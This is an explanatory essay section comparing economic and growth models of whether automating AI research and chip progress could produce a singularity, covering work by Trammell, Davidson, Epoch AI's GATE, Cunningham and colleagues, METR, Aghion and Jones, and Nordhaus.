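*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes looking for a strict singularity in real data by measuring how many percent the rate of improvement rises for each 1% rise in capability. If this figure always stays at or above some fixed level greater than 1%, capability becomes infinite in finite time. A single measurement above 1% would not be enough to show this. In Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A, the figure is always above 1% but keeps falling towards it, and A never becomes infinite.

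### How many researchers can work at once

Like manufacturing, research could delay a singularity. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that in standard growth models, research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

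In Trammell's model, research is limited by the number of researchers or by the technology for dividing up and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely, much like the example with a 12-month minimum. A high r is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but not sufficient.

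Trammell's argument also separates two benefits that price-performance combines. Cheaper chips let a company run more experiments side by side. But if each step of an experiment depends on the last, only faster chips or better methods will finish it sooner. If a dollar buys two chips instead of one, price-performance doubles, but that experiment takes just as long.

### Models in which AI improves hardware

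Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, connects compute to the share of human work that AI can do. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. That research increases effective compute, which allows still larger training runs.

One key parameter is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. Another is the "FLOP gap", the number of orders of magnitude between that amount and the smaller amount at which AI starts to affect the economy significantly. A small gap means a sudden transition. Davidson estimated r for hardware at about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, using data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022.

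Epoch AI adopted the FLOP gap in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. More compute automates more work, which raises output and pays for more compute. Hardware improves according to the equation

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−0.077) × I^0.14

where H is compute per dollar, I is annual spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant. By default, spending starts at $100 billion and H grows at a continuous rate of 27.5%, which compounds to 32% a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run estimate for real chips.

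Because the exponent on spending is small, extra money does little to speed up hardware progress. Doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10%. Doubling the growth rate would take about 140 times the budget, or $14 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculated the spending exponent by multiplying the exponent for research labour, 0.4, by 0.35, because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending.

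That adjustment is reasonable while people do the research, because researchers are scarce and take years to train. If AI did the research, a company could get more of it by buying more chips, and the exponent should move back towards 0.4. Doubling the growth rate would then take less than six times the budget. The default settings therefore suit the open claim better than the closed one, though users can change them.

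*GATE* also limits hardware growth in two ways. First, compute per dollar can rise at most 100,000-fold by default, and progress slows steadily, so the growth rate has halved by the time compute per dollar has risen about 300-fold. Second, expanding the world's compute quickly is very expensive. Under the default settings, adding as much compute in one year as the world already has would cost ten times the normal price of the chips. Buyers increased the world's AI compute 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 without paying anything like that premium, so this second limit looks too strong, at least for the recent boom.

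The model puts ceilings on hardware and software, so it can produce very fast growth but not an infinite amount of computing. It also leaves out technical progress in the rest of the economy because, as Epoch AI explains, including it would often produce unbounded growth, which is hard to calculate with the model's method. The absence of a strict singularity from the results is therefore not evidence against one.

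### Models that take compute as given

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if nobody added people or compute. They leave research on hardware to future work. Their finding that the feedback is probably still too weak, at 9% higher research productivity for each ECI point against a threshold of 15%, comes from the condition

returns to research × productivity gain per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

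Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They assume that ECI rises by 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The productivity gain per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. The 9% gain per point comes from spreading the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic engineers over a rise of 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

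The other two inputs are uncertain. One estimate they cite is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the returns to research to 2.1. The figure of 6.5 comes from a comparison across many models, so it may include some of the effect of better methods. The Llama models in an earlier section gained about 9 points from ten times the compute, or only 3.9 points for a factor of e. The table shows how the threshold changes.

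| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold with 6.5 ECI points | Threshold with 3.9 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15% | 26% |
| 10-fold a year | 7% | 12% |

The 9% gain exceeds the threshold in only one of the four cases, and only if the engineers' estimate is right. If their productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every case. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but that could change quickly if each new model helps researchers more than the last.

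In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. People continued to find improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If today's agents run out of useful ideas that early, cheaper chips would reduce the cost of their research, but running more copies would not add many discoveries. However, this was one task, and the agents' progress was measured in a single run.

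The current model from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, also concentrates on software. Besides the number of AI researchers, it accounts for their "research taste", which includes skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better taste lets a company learn more from the same chips. The model takes the growth of compute as an input rather than calculating it, so it can describe a software explosion but not one in which AI speeds up hardware progress.

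### When profits buy more chips

Even if AI research can't sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips. In the extended model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of this economic loop and the research loop add together. Their figures of 9% and 6.5 give the research loop a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loop would need to add 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1. They have not yet estimated the economic loop's strength, and they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

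*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates both loops together. When AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the simple simulation reached a singularity within six years. This is striking because it does not require AI to take over most chip research. But the simulation was fitted to recent trends in AI progress, and as the chip example showed, a fixed delay can turn a singularity into ordinary fast growth.

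Automating production may matter more than automating research. In their review of economic growth under transformative AI, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of making more machines, even without automated research. Automated research would speed up this growth but might not cause it alone. The finding supports the view that robots and factories could eventually drive very fast growth, but not that they would do so soon. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops outside algorithms could take 5 to 20 years, and loops in algorithms a few months.

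### The tasks that improve least

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why automating most tasks may not be enough. If every task is essential, the ones that improve least hold back total output. Suppose output depends on many equally important tasks:

output = [average of xᵖ]^(1/p)

Here x is the amount of work done on each task, and a negative p puts a ceiling on output, as in the earlier formula for research. The table uses p = −0.65, the default in *GATE*, and assumes that AI does unlimited work on the tasks it has automated.

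| Share of tasks automated | Highest output if people stay in their old tasks | Highest output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 350 times |
| 99% | 1,200 times | 120,000 times |

Going from 90% to 99% automation matters far more than going from nothing to 50%. If the share of tasks left to people halved every year and they stayed in their old tasks, maximum output would rise 2.9-fold a year, which is still exponential growth. An explosion would require AI to automate the remaining tasks faster than that. Consistent with this, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

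The argument helps explain why, as Felten observed, computing improved ten-billion-fold without transforming human life. As arithmetic became almost free, other tasks increasingly limited how much people could produce.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was escaping this limit in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He tested whether computing can easily replace other inputs. If it can, businesses should spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity should grow faster and faster. Capital's share had risen, as the theory predicts, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

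His data predate the AI investment boom, so the tests need repeating. The theory would probably do better now on tests based on investment, since companies are spending far more on computing. The evidence on productivity is weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Heavy spending on chips shows that investors expect computing to replace other inputs, but evidence that it is doing so would have to come from productivity figures.

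### If price-performance grew twice as fast

A useful way to compare the models is to double the exponential growth rate of price-performance, from 1.49-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, and hold everything else fixed.

In a compute-centric model like Davidson's, cheaper and more efficient hardware would let AI cross the FLOP gap sooner. The illustrative table below assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude and leaves out any feedback from AI to research.

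| What else is growing | Time to cross the gap now | With doubled price-performance growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending 1.7-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold | 4.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Algorithms 3-fold a year, flat spending | 6.2 years | 4.9 years |
| Nothing else | 23 years | 12 years |

Cheaper chips matter most when spending and algorithms have stalled. At recent rates, doubling the growth rate of price-performance would save only about nine months, but it would save more than a decade if spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving.

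Users of *GATE* can try this by doubling θ, but the result depends on their other settings. At first, the same spending would add less than twice as much compute, because the extra cost of rapid expansion applies to the amount of compute added, not the number of chips. If the world was already adding as much compute each year as it already had, and chips suddenly delivered twice as much compute per dollar, the same spending would add only about 28% more compute. This matters less over time, because if spending and price-performance both grow steadily, compute eventually grows at their combined rate.

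Cunningham and colleagues' test deliberately holds compute fixed, so it doesn't examine whether cheaper hardware could lead to a singularity. Cheaper chips would speed up AI progress without changing whether it could sustain itself. The AI Futures Project's model could include cheaper chips only as faster growth in its compute forecast, so it can't show where the improvement would come from.

| Model | How chips improve | Effect of doubling price-performance growth |
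|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI takes over more of the research | About nine months saved in the example above |
| GATE | Spending on research, up to a ceiling | Depends on the settings; small at first |
| Cunningham and colleagues | They don't, because compute is fixed | No answer |
| AI Futures Project | Outside the model | No separate answer |

The effect appears larger in Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizons, where algorithms improve only through experiments that need compute. If training compute grew about 7.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the horizon's growth rate would eventually rise by about 25%. Even that would not produce an explosion, because human engineers who doubled the growth of price-performance would not change the returns to research. They would only bring forward the date when AI might take over their work.
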